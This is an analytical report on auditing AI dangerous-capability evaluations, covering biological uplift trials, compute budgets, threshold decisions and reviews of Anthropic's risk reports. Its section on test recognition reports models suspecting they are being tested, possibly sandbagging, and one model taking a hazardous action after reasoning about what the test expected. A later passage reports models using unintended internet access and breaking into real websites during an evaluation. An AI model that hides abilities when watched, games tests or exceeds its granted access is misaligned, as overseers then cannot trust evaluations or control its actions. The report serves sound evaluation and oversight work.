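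**Participants.** Half of the people in the laboratory trial were studying biology or a related science, so they may have needed less help than graduates in English. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience in testing and prompting AI models, and ten people produced nearly all of the roughly 390 written answers. Comparing each person with herself removes differences in ability, but it doesn't show that ten other people would gain as much.

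On several of the tests, people scored only if they picked out every true statement in a list. This can make a moderate gain in knowledge look like a fivefold gain in performance. If a list has five statements and people judge each one independently, raising their accuracy per statement from 55 to 77 per cent raises the share of perfect answers from 5 to 27 per cent.

The models can't explain much of the gap, since both studies used leading models from the summer of 2025. The difference in safeguards would narrow the gap, because only the laboratory trial switched off the safety classifiers. We can't tell how much each remaining difference contributed, because the studies differ in all of them at once. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. It recommends measuring five things separately: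 finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. A future trial could do this by giving the same people a written test and a laboratory task on the same procedure.

The long virology task, the exception in the table, shows how much the comparison matters. The researchers gave all participants the key scientific paper, and AI no longer helped. They think this is because the task had changed from finding the method to interpreting it. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the models had also refused some requests and part of the instructions was missing. The result is relevant to attackers who would already have the paper, but it understates what AI adds for those who would have to find it.

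Models working alone often beat the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 per cent and novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent. The novices' score understates what the models can do on their own, though it may accurately reflect what novices would achieve with them.

Evaluators can also draw too broad a conclusion from a narrow task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of one virus with either the new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The developer acknowledges that the sample was small, that one participant's result was an outlier and that the result may not apply to other threats. It still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. Comparing two models can show which helps more, but the results could be equal even if both helped a great deal.

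### People: students as stand-ins for attackers

Evaluators often use students because they can recruit enough of them to form two similar groups. Attackers may be more determined than students on hourly pay, and they can ask other people for help, which Active Site's participants could not do. But attackers may also do worse than students, because they would have to find materials and build a laboratory in secret. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that most covert programmes start with little relevant expertise, and that secrecy hinders learning.

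These differences affect measured uplift only if they change the gap between people with and without AI. Suppose 5 per cent of students succeed without AI and 10 per cent succeed with it. If more determined people would succeed twice as often, with or without AI, their success rates would be 10 and 20 per cent. The ratio would still be two, but the gap would grow from five percentage points to ten.

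The main dispute about novices concerns tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words. If making a weapon depends on it, even perfect written instructions from a model may be little use to a beginner. Brent and McKelvey argue in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that relying on this barrier gives a false sense of security. They describe a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who taught himself the chemistry to build a bomb. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of the paper, they consider his work more complex than the laboratory work used to handle animal viruses. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and report that all gave accurate guidance for reconstructing a known virus.

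One successful bomb-maker shows that the feat is possible, but people who tried and failed leave fewer records, so his case can't show how often a beginner would succeed. He also succeeded without AI, which suggests that persistence mattered more than any model. The conversations with AI models show what the models could explain to researchers who knew what to ask and could recognise a correct answer, but not that a beginner could have got the same guidance or carried it out.

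Ouagrham-Gormley replies that tacit knowledge includes more than unwritten tips. Some of it belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up, and some is so habitual that a scientist doesn't know she is using it. Her main example is a Soviet factory that had detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon but needed five years and a visit from the original scientists to produce it. She adds that beginners can't tell when a model's instructions are wrong. Her anthrax example concerns production for a state's arsenal, though, and a small group might settle for something much cruder.

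Active Site's trial gives some support to both sides. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on sterile technique and on judging the cells' health by eye, yet 55 per cent of people without AI managed it, which fits Brent and McKelvey's view. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong materials and the novices failed to notice, as Ouagrham-Gormley would have predicted. But people can write down which materials to use, so a more accurate model could remove this obstacle. An auditor shouldn't treat novices' lack of tacit knowledge as permanent reassurance when some of the failures were the model's factual errors.

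### Whether help to experts matters more

The case for studying novices is that there are far more of them. The case for studying experts is that each one is much closer to succeeding. A simple formula combines the two:

added successes = number of people who try × (chance of success with AI − chance without it)

Suppose 100 novices and two experts each make one attempt, and AI raises each novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent and each expert's from 10 to 20 per cent. AI adds 0.2 expected successes in each group, although it triples the novices' chance and only doubles the experts'. Comparing only the ratios would make the novices look like the bigger problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes a similar point about states and well-funded groups, which may gain less in relative terms but do more damage with a modest improvement. It also singles out insiders, whose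 authorised access lets them get around many safeguards.

Experts may also benefit earlier than novices, because they ask better questions and catch more mistakes. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, biologists with doctorates gained more accuracy from GPT-4 than students did, though neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI's correction. If experts do gain first, a lack of uplift among novices is only weak evidence that experts have not already become more dangerous.

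Trials with experts are harder to run. According to a METR article on the Active Site trial, experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. Experts also differ more from one another, so small random groups can easily end up unequal. Evaluators could use Zhang and colleagues' design and have each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, with half starting with AI. Which group to study depends on the claim. Anthropic's two thresholds for biological weapons concern different groups, so a trial with one group can't replace a trial with the other.

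### Time: results that are out of date on publication

Active Site ran its trial from June 26 to August 22, 2025, and published the results on February 18, 2026. According to METR, four new leading models came out during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. The results therefore mostly describe models that their developers had already replaced by publication. In METR's original data, the length of software tasks that leading models can handle doubled every four months, which would mean about two doublings between the first session and publication. Progress in biology may be faster or slower.

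This kind of ageing is different from temporal leakage (L3.1), in which a model scores too high because it has learned something from after the date at which the test is set. That would happen, for example, if somebody asked a model trained in March 2026 to forecast the result of Active Site's trial, which was already public. The result of an out-of-date trial can be entirely right about the old models and wrong only when applied to new ones. Since new models are usually more capable, it will usually understate the danger.

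Adding models during a trial makes the result an average over several versions. Zhang and colleagues, who added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their trial, found no significant effect on the results, and only 11 per cent of participants used it. In Active Site's trial, some tasks opened later than others, so participants had newer models for a larger share of the time on the later tasks. An auditor could mistake the effect of a better model for a difference between tasks.

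Old results are still useful if claims based on them are dated. Gupta and colleagues, for example, cite RAND's finding of no significant effect and add that it covered models "as of summer 2023". Evaluators can also retest the step that limited people's performance. In Active Site's case, they could ask a new model to choose the materials for assembling DNA. If it chooses correctly where the 2025 models failed, the old result no longer supports a claim about the new model.

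A METR author proposes twice-yearly trials only for cases where a developer can reverse its decision. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards after a worrying result, but not once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), because anyone may then have a copy.

### Effort: computing budget, tools and safeguards

A low score may mean only that the model ran out of computing budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute by giving models far more tokens than usual and letting them submit several answers. The last column below divides each gain by the logarithm of the increase in budget, because the increases varied so much:

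gain per tenfold increase = gain / log₁₀(larger budget / usual budget)

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
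| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro both seem to gain little from a larger token budget, but the TerminalBench budget grew by only about a third, and scores were still rising quickly when the tokens ran out. The figures are rough because gains varied widely between models and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a larger budget made almost no difference, so a modest budget isn't always a flaw.

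The results on hacking matter most for dangerous capabilities. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 hacking puzzles with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at the limit, so none of their scores is an upper bound on what the model can do. Newer models also made better use of large token budgets, so a developer that keeps the same small budget every year may miss a growing share of its models' ability.

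An evaluator should also give the model the same feedback an attacker would get. In part of the study, the models were told whether each answer was right and could try again, up to 999 times. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly raised scores by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A hacker gets such feedback, because an attack on a computer either works or doesn't. But a person planning a biological weapon wouldn't know which of ten plans was right, so giving the model credit for any correct answer among many would overstate how much it helps.

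New tools can make an old result too low even if the model hasn't changed. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology software that makes fewer errors when analysing DNA sequences, and a METR author notes that outside developers may need months to build useful tools around a model.

As in RAND's study, leaving safeguards on suits a claim about what the public could obtain, but not one about the model itself. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of people with AI did not indicate any trouble with safeguards. The researchers' conclusion that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use goes too far, because the participants were answering test questions, many of which may be acceptable under a safeguard meant to stop requests for weapons.

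### Behaviour: models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may act more safely than it would in real use, or deliberately do worse on a dangerous task (sandbagging). It might also cheat because it predicts that its actions will have no real consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues at LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed each model 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked it to identify which were which. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

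These scores may be partly due to leakage. Chats made up 76 per cent of the test transcripts but only 56 per cent of the real ones, and the rest were records of agents at work. A model that labelled every chat a test and everything else real would have an AUC of about 0.60. Li and colleagues also found that every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and that the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Their adjustment for this removes only part of the effect.

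They also asked the models directly, so the study shows what models can recognise when asked, not how often they suspect a test unprompted. *SayDo* (November 2026), a study of models that control robots, looked for unprompted suspicion of being tested in the models' written reasoning during hazardous tasks. This suspicion appeared in 19 per cent of runs where the model replied once and 6 per cent of runs where it acted step by step and saw the results. Most cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the runs where it suspected a test and 39 per cent of its other runs.

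If suspicion caused that whole difference, a test in which the model was suspicious 19 per cent of the time would understate its unsafe actions by about three percentage points (0.19 × 15). But the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests, and a model might refuse them because of the danger. Suspicion also doesn't always make a model more careful. In one run, a model reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse, decided that it was probably expected to take the action, and took it.

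Counting suspicious remarks also misses suspicion that a model doesn't write down. *SayDo* reports no such remarks from Claude Fable 5.2, but the researchers could see only summaries of its reasoning. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links different kinds of suspicion to different behaviour, so it recommends reporting each kind separately. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on 37 open models.

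None of these studies shows that a model hid a dangerous ability. To hide one, a model would have to recognise the test, have a reason to do badly, be able to do badly on purpose, and then do so. Li and colleagues measured only recognition, and *SayDo* measured safe conduct, which can improve during a test without any change in the model's abilities. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to look for sandbagging, and a low score is only weak evidence against it.

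A more direct check is to compare the model's success rates on two versions of the same tasks, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. Small drops are hard to detect because an evaluator would need about 1,560 independent attempts at each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 45 per cent. Evaluators with access to the model's internal activity can also suppress the signals associated with recognising a test, which researchers have shown can change a model's behaviour. Another option is to train the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score then rises by more than such brief training could explain, it probably had the ability already.

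### Listing the mismatches

An auditor can put these checks together in four steps.

1. Write down the people, task, models, effort and safeguards in the claim, and beside them what the evaluation used.
2. For each difference, estimate how it would change results with the model and, separately, results without it.
3. Record whether the evaluation's estimate is probably too high, probably too low or uncertain, and why.
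4. Find the difference most likely to change the conclusion, then test it or narrow the claim.

Suppose a developer cited Active Site's trial to claim that late-2026 models without safeguards would give little uplift to a small group of biology graduates.

| Part | In the trial | In the claim | Measured uplift is probably |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Mostly undergraduates, working alone | Biology graduates, working together | Uncertain: they would do better with and without AI |
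| Task | Separate tasks in an equipped laboratory | The whole project, including obtaining materials | Uncertain: the trial didn't measure help with the missing steps |
| Models | Summer 2025 | Late 2026 | Too low |
| Effort | 156 hours, after four hours' training in using AI | Months of practice, with specialised tools | Too low |
| Safeguards | No safety classifiers | None | About right |
| Behaviour | Ordinary questions from people at work | The same | About right: such questions give few signs of a test |

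Both mismatches whose effect has a known direction make the measured uplift too low, so the auditor should reject the claim as it stands. The newer models are the easiest to check, and the auditor can start with the choice of materials for assembling DNA.

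## Check the step from results to a capability threshold

An evaluation can pass all the earlier checks and still lead to a bad decision, because developers have to turn its results into a judgement about safeguards. They do this in four steps. They describe a dangerous level of ability in words, choose a measurable proxy for it, set a cut-off on that measure, and decide how to treat an uncertain result. The table shows the steps for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025.

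| Step | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- |
| Threshold in words | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons such as a pandemic virus |
| Measurable stand-in | Expert graders' scores for written plans to acquire a biological weapon |
| Cut-off | Five times the score of people who had only the internet |
| Rule for uncertainty | Use the stronger safeguards unless the company can rule the threshold out |

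Any of these steps can go wrong even if the others are sound. The stand-in may be too easy, because making a good plan is easier than making a weapon. The cut-off may be arbitrary, and Epoch AI couldn't tell where Anthropic's came from. An auditor should check that the developer put all four steps in writing and settled them before it had the results.

### Ruling a threshold in and ruling it out

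Suppose a developer decides that a model crosses its threshold if it doubles people's success rate (an invented cut-off). The developer then gets the main result of Active Site's laboratory trial, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The whole interval would have to lie above two to show that the model has crossed the threshold, or below two to rule that out. Because the interval includes two, the trial does neither.

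Reports often call such a result "not significant", which only means that the interval includes one, the value for no effect. It doesn't establish whether the interval includes the cut-off. Only the first row of this table is real.

| 95 per cent interval for the ratio | Significant effect? | Twofold threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.24 to 2.62 | No | Undecided |
| 0.7 to 1.6 | No | Ruled out |
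| 1.2 to 1.8 | Yes | Ruled out |
| 1.3 to 3.5 | Yes | Undecided |
| 2.3 to 4.1 | Yes | Ruled in |

A developer could report "no significant uplift" for both of the first two rows, even though one trial is inconclusive and the other is reassuring.

Active Site's result is somewhat reassuring, because a trial like this would give a ratio of 0.79 or less only about 6 per cent of the time if the true ratio were two. But showing that the ratio is below two would take a much larger trial. If the models made no difference and 6.6 per cent of people succeeded in both groups, the developer would need about 460 people per group, six times as many as Active Site had, for an 80 per cent chance that the whole interval would fall below two.

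Until somebody runs that trial, the decision depends on the developer's rule for handling uncertainty. A developer that must act unless it can rule the threshold out would strengthen its safeguards after this result, while one that acts only on proof would do nothing. The stricter rule also gives developers a reason to replace a weak trial with a better one, since they need strong evidence to avoid extra safeguards, whereas the looser rule lets them avoid those safeguards by running trials too small to find anything.

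### What each mistake costs

Choosing between the rules means weighing a false alarm against false reassurance. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and H the expected harm from a dangerous model without them. Acting wastes (1 − p) × C on average, and not acting costs p × H, so the developer should act when

p > C / (C + H)

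If the harm would be 20 times the cost of the safeguards, the developer should act once p exceeds 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. This assumes that the safeguards work perfectly. If they would prevent only half the harm, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Safeguards do fail. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the filters that block dangerous biology and chemistry.

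Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains why the company thinks H is large. A virus could spread far beyond the first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard kits have made materials easier to get. Anthropic calls the risk improbable but severe, and says its staff disagree about how large the risk is.

A sceptic could object that the formula can make testing irrelevant to the decision. If H were 10,000 times C, the developer should act at a probability of 0.01 per cent, and no affordable trial could show that the probability was lower than that. False alarms also do harm that isn't financial. Filters can block legitimate biologists, and a company that keeps acting on weak evidence may come under pressure to drop the rule.

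The sceptic is right that a developer needs to say in advance how much evidence would be enough. The case for precaution is still strong when the developer can reverse it, for example by removing a filter next year, because an attack can't be undone. The developer also has to specify which results would let it relax the safeguards, or provisional measures will become permanent by default.

### Claude Opus 4 and the fivefold cut-off

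In its system card, Anthropic stated that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold for AI Safety Level 3, a package of safeguards against misuse and theft. It released the model with those safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action" because it could not clearly rule out that the model had passed the threshold. It did rule out the need for the next level. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, at the same time with the lower level of protection.

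The two-day planning trial, one of the ten biological evaluations of Opus 4, had eight to ten people in each group. The internet-only group scored 25 per cent, and Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53, which puts the group with Opus 4 at about 63 per cent. The cut-off for "significant additional risk" was an uplift of five.

Epoch AI noticed that a fivefold uplift from 25 per cent would require a score of 125 per cent. If scores stop at 100 per cent, the largest possible uplift is fourfold, and no model could cross the cut-off, however dangerous it was. Epoch AI acknowledges that the scale may go higher, but Anthropic published neither the range of scores nor the marking scheme.

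The ratio also depends heavily on the control group. If the internet-only group had scored 12.5 per cent, the same plans from the other group would have counted as a fivefold uplift. With so few people, a few unusually high or low control scores could change the ratio a lot. For example, if individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, nine people per group would give an interval of roughly 1.4 to 4.6 for the ratio.

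Even that wide interval lies below five, so a developer that looked only at this trial and this cut-off might have ruled out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Anthropic also considered stronger results on virus acquisition tasks and more worrying red-team sessions. Several outside testers told the company that the model's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Using judgement in this way was defensible, but it means the published cut-off did not determine the decision.

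Anthropic also ran a laboratory pilot in 2024 in which eight people attempted basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no uplift, which seemed to point the other way, but everyone did surprisingly well, so the model had little room to help. Anthropic concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence in either direction, though it took the success of the internet-only group as a hint that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than many people think.

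Epoch AI examined the evaluations of eight companies and found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, yet it thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding the safeguards. Safeguards can be justified when evaluations can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, even if they don't show that it has. Written tests leave out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory, so they can't prove that an amateur would succeed, but by mid-2025 the models did too well on them for anyone to be confident that amateurs would fail.

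Anthropic's treatment of Sonnet 4 suggests that the rule still distinguished between models in 2025, although a developer could conceivably say "we cannot rule it out" about every model. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed the lower of its current thresholds for these weapons. Since then, the open question has been whether a model has passed the higher one.

### Many tests, easy tests and shared flaws

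A developer with ten tests needs a rule for combining their results. Suppose the tests are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly showing that a safe model has crossed the line set for that test. If one crossing is enough to raise the alarm, the chance of a false alarm is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Requiring a crossing on all ten tests avoids this but would usually miss a dangerous model. If each test has an 80 per cent chance of catching such a model, all ten will do so only 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰).

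Under the first rule, a developer can reduce its chance of an alarm by running fewer tests. With four tests instead of ten, the chance of a false alarm falls to 34 per cent. Epoch AI counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. A developer that hasn't set its rule in advance can also choose which tests count after seeing the results. An auditor should ask for the full list of tests, including any the developer ran but didn't report.

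Also, once models do well on a test, it can no longer show that they fall below a capability threshold. A model that fails an easy biology test probably couldn't manage the real task, but one that passes may or may not manage it, because the real task is harder. Epoch AI found that two of the three most common public biology tests were already largely saturated in June 2025.

The same thing happened to tests of AI research. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it picked 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had previously tested, and METR could not set a limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it had watched the model choose poor measures of success on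 an open-ended task and the results fitted the existing trend. That judgement is reasonable, but the tasks alone no longer ruled anything out.

Adding more tests doesn't help much if they share a weakness. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous ability one time in five. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the evaluators used the same weak prompts throughout and that these hide the ability in every test, the chance of missing it is at least 10 per cent, and a sixth test with the same prompts would not bring it below that.

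Anthropic's August 2026 argument about misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer would reject) consists of eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning something harmful without revealing it in their written reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. He adds that the evidence for it comes from tests, and that a model with such capabilities might recognise that it is being tested.

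Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice bad behaviour as reliably as it suggests. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, which it began after similar problems at OpenAI.

In October, METR published its own assessment of that part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld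 from the public also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested.

Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities may not hold for the next model. It also depends on the tests of those abilities, many of which are now too easy for the models. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so their review was not a second, independent test. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. An outside reviewer working from a developer's report can find bad reasoning in it, but can't supply evidence that the developer never collected.

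### When a staff survey replaces the tests

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could do AI research without people. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to the surrounding tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

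METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, completed in spring 2026, lists several problems with this survey. The most serious is that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. People who thought the chance was 1 per cent would have given the same answer as people who thought it was 49 per cent. If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, the precaution is worth taking once the chance exceeds about 5 per cent, and Anthropic couldn't learn from the survey whether its staff put the chance above or below that.

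Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. When Anthropic contacted them, they explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model after thinking further. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. But checking only the worrying answers biases the count, just as reviewing only a model's failures does. If 30 per cent of people would change their answer when asked again, rechecking the five would leave an average of 3.5 worrying answers, while rechecking all 16 would give an average of 6.8.

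One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add the word "modest" to the report's description of the improved tools.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its introduction, addressed to staff, described the survey as a main input to "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". After its earlier experiments on software developers, METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option for "very unlikely", such as below 1 per cent, or a free choice of percentage.

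METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, over months of public use, that the model had automated any important field. Much of that evidence came after the release, so it could not have justified releasing the model. An auditor should assess whether a developer had good grounds at the time separately from whether it turned out to be right.

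She should also compare a report's summary with its detailed sections. In the summary of the February report, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "far from" able to automate research fully. In the section METR reviewed, Anthropic made the weaker claim that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point.

### When the threshold changes

In the worked example, a developer that saw the interval of 0.24 to 2.62 before choosing its cut-off could pick three instead of two and claim to have ruled out the threshold. Rewording a threshold can have the same effect. Anthropic revised two thresholds in the version of its policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, and its August risk report assesses the models as of a week later. The timing doesn't show that results prompted the changes, but an auditor would want to know which results Anthropic's staff had seen when they drafted them.

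The two revisions are quite different. For novel biological weapons, Mowshowitz thinks the new text is too narrow, because it covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts and leaves out other ways the model could help. He accepts that developers sometimes need to relax a rule, since they would otherwise have to make their rules lax from the start. But he thinks they should need a much stronger justification to change a rule when a model is about to cross the threshold it sets.

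The old threshold for AI research concerned full automation. METR had argued that a test for this would miss an important case, because AI could speed up progress enormously by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction. The revision fixes this weakness. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the new threshold, which a model crosses if capabilities are improving, or are expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

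An auditor can handle either kind of revision by applying the old and new wording to the same evidence and reporting both answers. If the answers agree, the change made no difference this time. If the model passes only under the new wording, the developer should have to explain, without reference to that model, why the old wording was wrong.

The new threshold also turned the invented twofold example into a real one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The uncertainty is too large for the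 difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, yet the public wording suggested that the model was clearly below the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this early warning threshold. Most of the METR team estimated that in October Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. According to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about as well, gave 1.1 to 2.9.

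All of these ranges include two, so the evidence does not establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that it has. Anthropic says in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Part of the disagreement may come from the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20 per cent above METR's average, a 1.9-fold speed-up would count as only 1.6-fold under the policy. METR also noted that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

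Readers can't settle the matter themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

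## Choose audits that would catch the likely errors

An auditor can ask a developer to explain in writing why an evaluation is sound, or she can inspect the evaluation herself. A written explanation takes little time, so she can request one for every test, but it is only as reliable as the person who writes it. Inspection takes longer and usually needs access that the developer controls, so she should use it to check for errors that are likely and could change the conclusion.

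### Written forms

Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheet uses 21 questions to guide researchers through the three arguments described earlier: that the training and test data are cleanly separated, that the features are legitimate, and that the test set fits the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan say that most papers in their area make none of these arguments, though some partly address the first by reporting results on held-out data.

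They tried the sheet on the four faulty civil war papers and found that it would have detected every type of leak. This was an easy test, because they already knew where the errors were. The result shows that the questions cover those errors, but not that researchers who had made one would have noticed it while filling in the sheet. Muchlinski's group could have honestly answered that it kept a separate test set, without realising that its method of filling in missing values had leaked the outcomes into the data.

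REFORMS, a 32-item checklist that 19 researchers from several fields agreed on in 2023, is broader. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, its items are meant to catch errors of interpretation as well as errors in the analysis, such as leakage. One error of interpretation is claiming that a model is ready for clinical use after testing it in only one setting. Developers make a similar error when they read "no significant uplift" as "no uplift". The researchers who introduced REFORMS call a checklist "far from enough".

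*STREAM (ChemBio)* is more relevant here because it applies to chemical and biological benchmarks. A developer who follows it states which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, how the evaluators built and graded the test, which safeguards were active, and how people did on the same questions. The developer also reports how long staff had to interpret the results before release, which can reveal that a test came too late to affect the decision. But the standard covers the quality of the report, not the evaluation, so a developer could follow it fully and still report a bad test. Its summary checklist has no question about contamination.

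A form is also useless if nobody fills it in. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) therefore built software, described in *Evaluation Cards*, that collects published details automatically and flags what is missing. They ran it on about 102,000 results from 5,816 models, covering benchmarks of all kinds. In 96.5 per cent of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported scores, these differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in about half the cases.

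Angulo and colleagues propose a shorter form to accompany each published score. It has four fields: results for subgroups of questions, the elicitation budget, the status of each type of contamination, and whether outsiders can generate new questions of the same kind. The contamination field covers the four training types and a fifth, "acquired", which means solution contamination.

For each type, the evaluator writes "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". An evaluator who writes "unknown" should give a reason, such as that nobody could check, that nobody did check, or that the answer is confidential. An auditor can use the reason to decide what to ask for next. For example, a developer has its own transcripts, so if it didn't check them for solution contamination, it still can.

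### What two outside coders found

Angulo and colleagues tested whether outsiders could apply this scheme. They gave two coders 41 documents: 21 from seven organisations and 20 research papers on evaluation. The final sample had 38 documents. For the first capability score in each, the coders recorded whether the document fully reported, only mentioned or left out each of eight items.

| Item | Documents that fully reported it | How often the coders agreed | Kappa |
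| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results for subgroups | 39% | 45% | 0.18 |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 48% | 0.10 |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 69% | 0.33 |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 83% | 0.31 |
| Distributional contamination | 8% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Acquired contamination | 5% | 55% | 0.24 |
| A way to generate new questions | 11% | 59% | 0.35 |

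(The agreement figures cover 29 documents. The rate for acquired contamination covers the 21 documents where the model had some way to look up answers.)

No document addressed all five types of contamination. The figure for acquired contamination represents a single document.

Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

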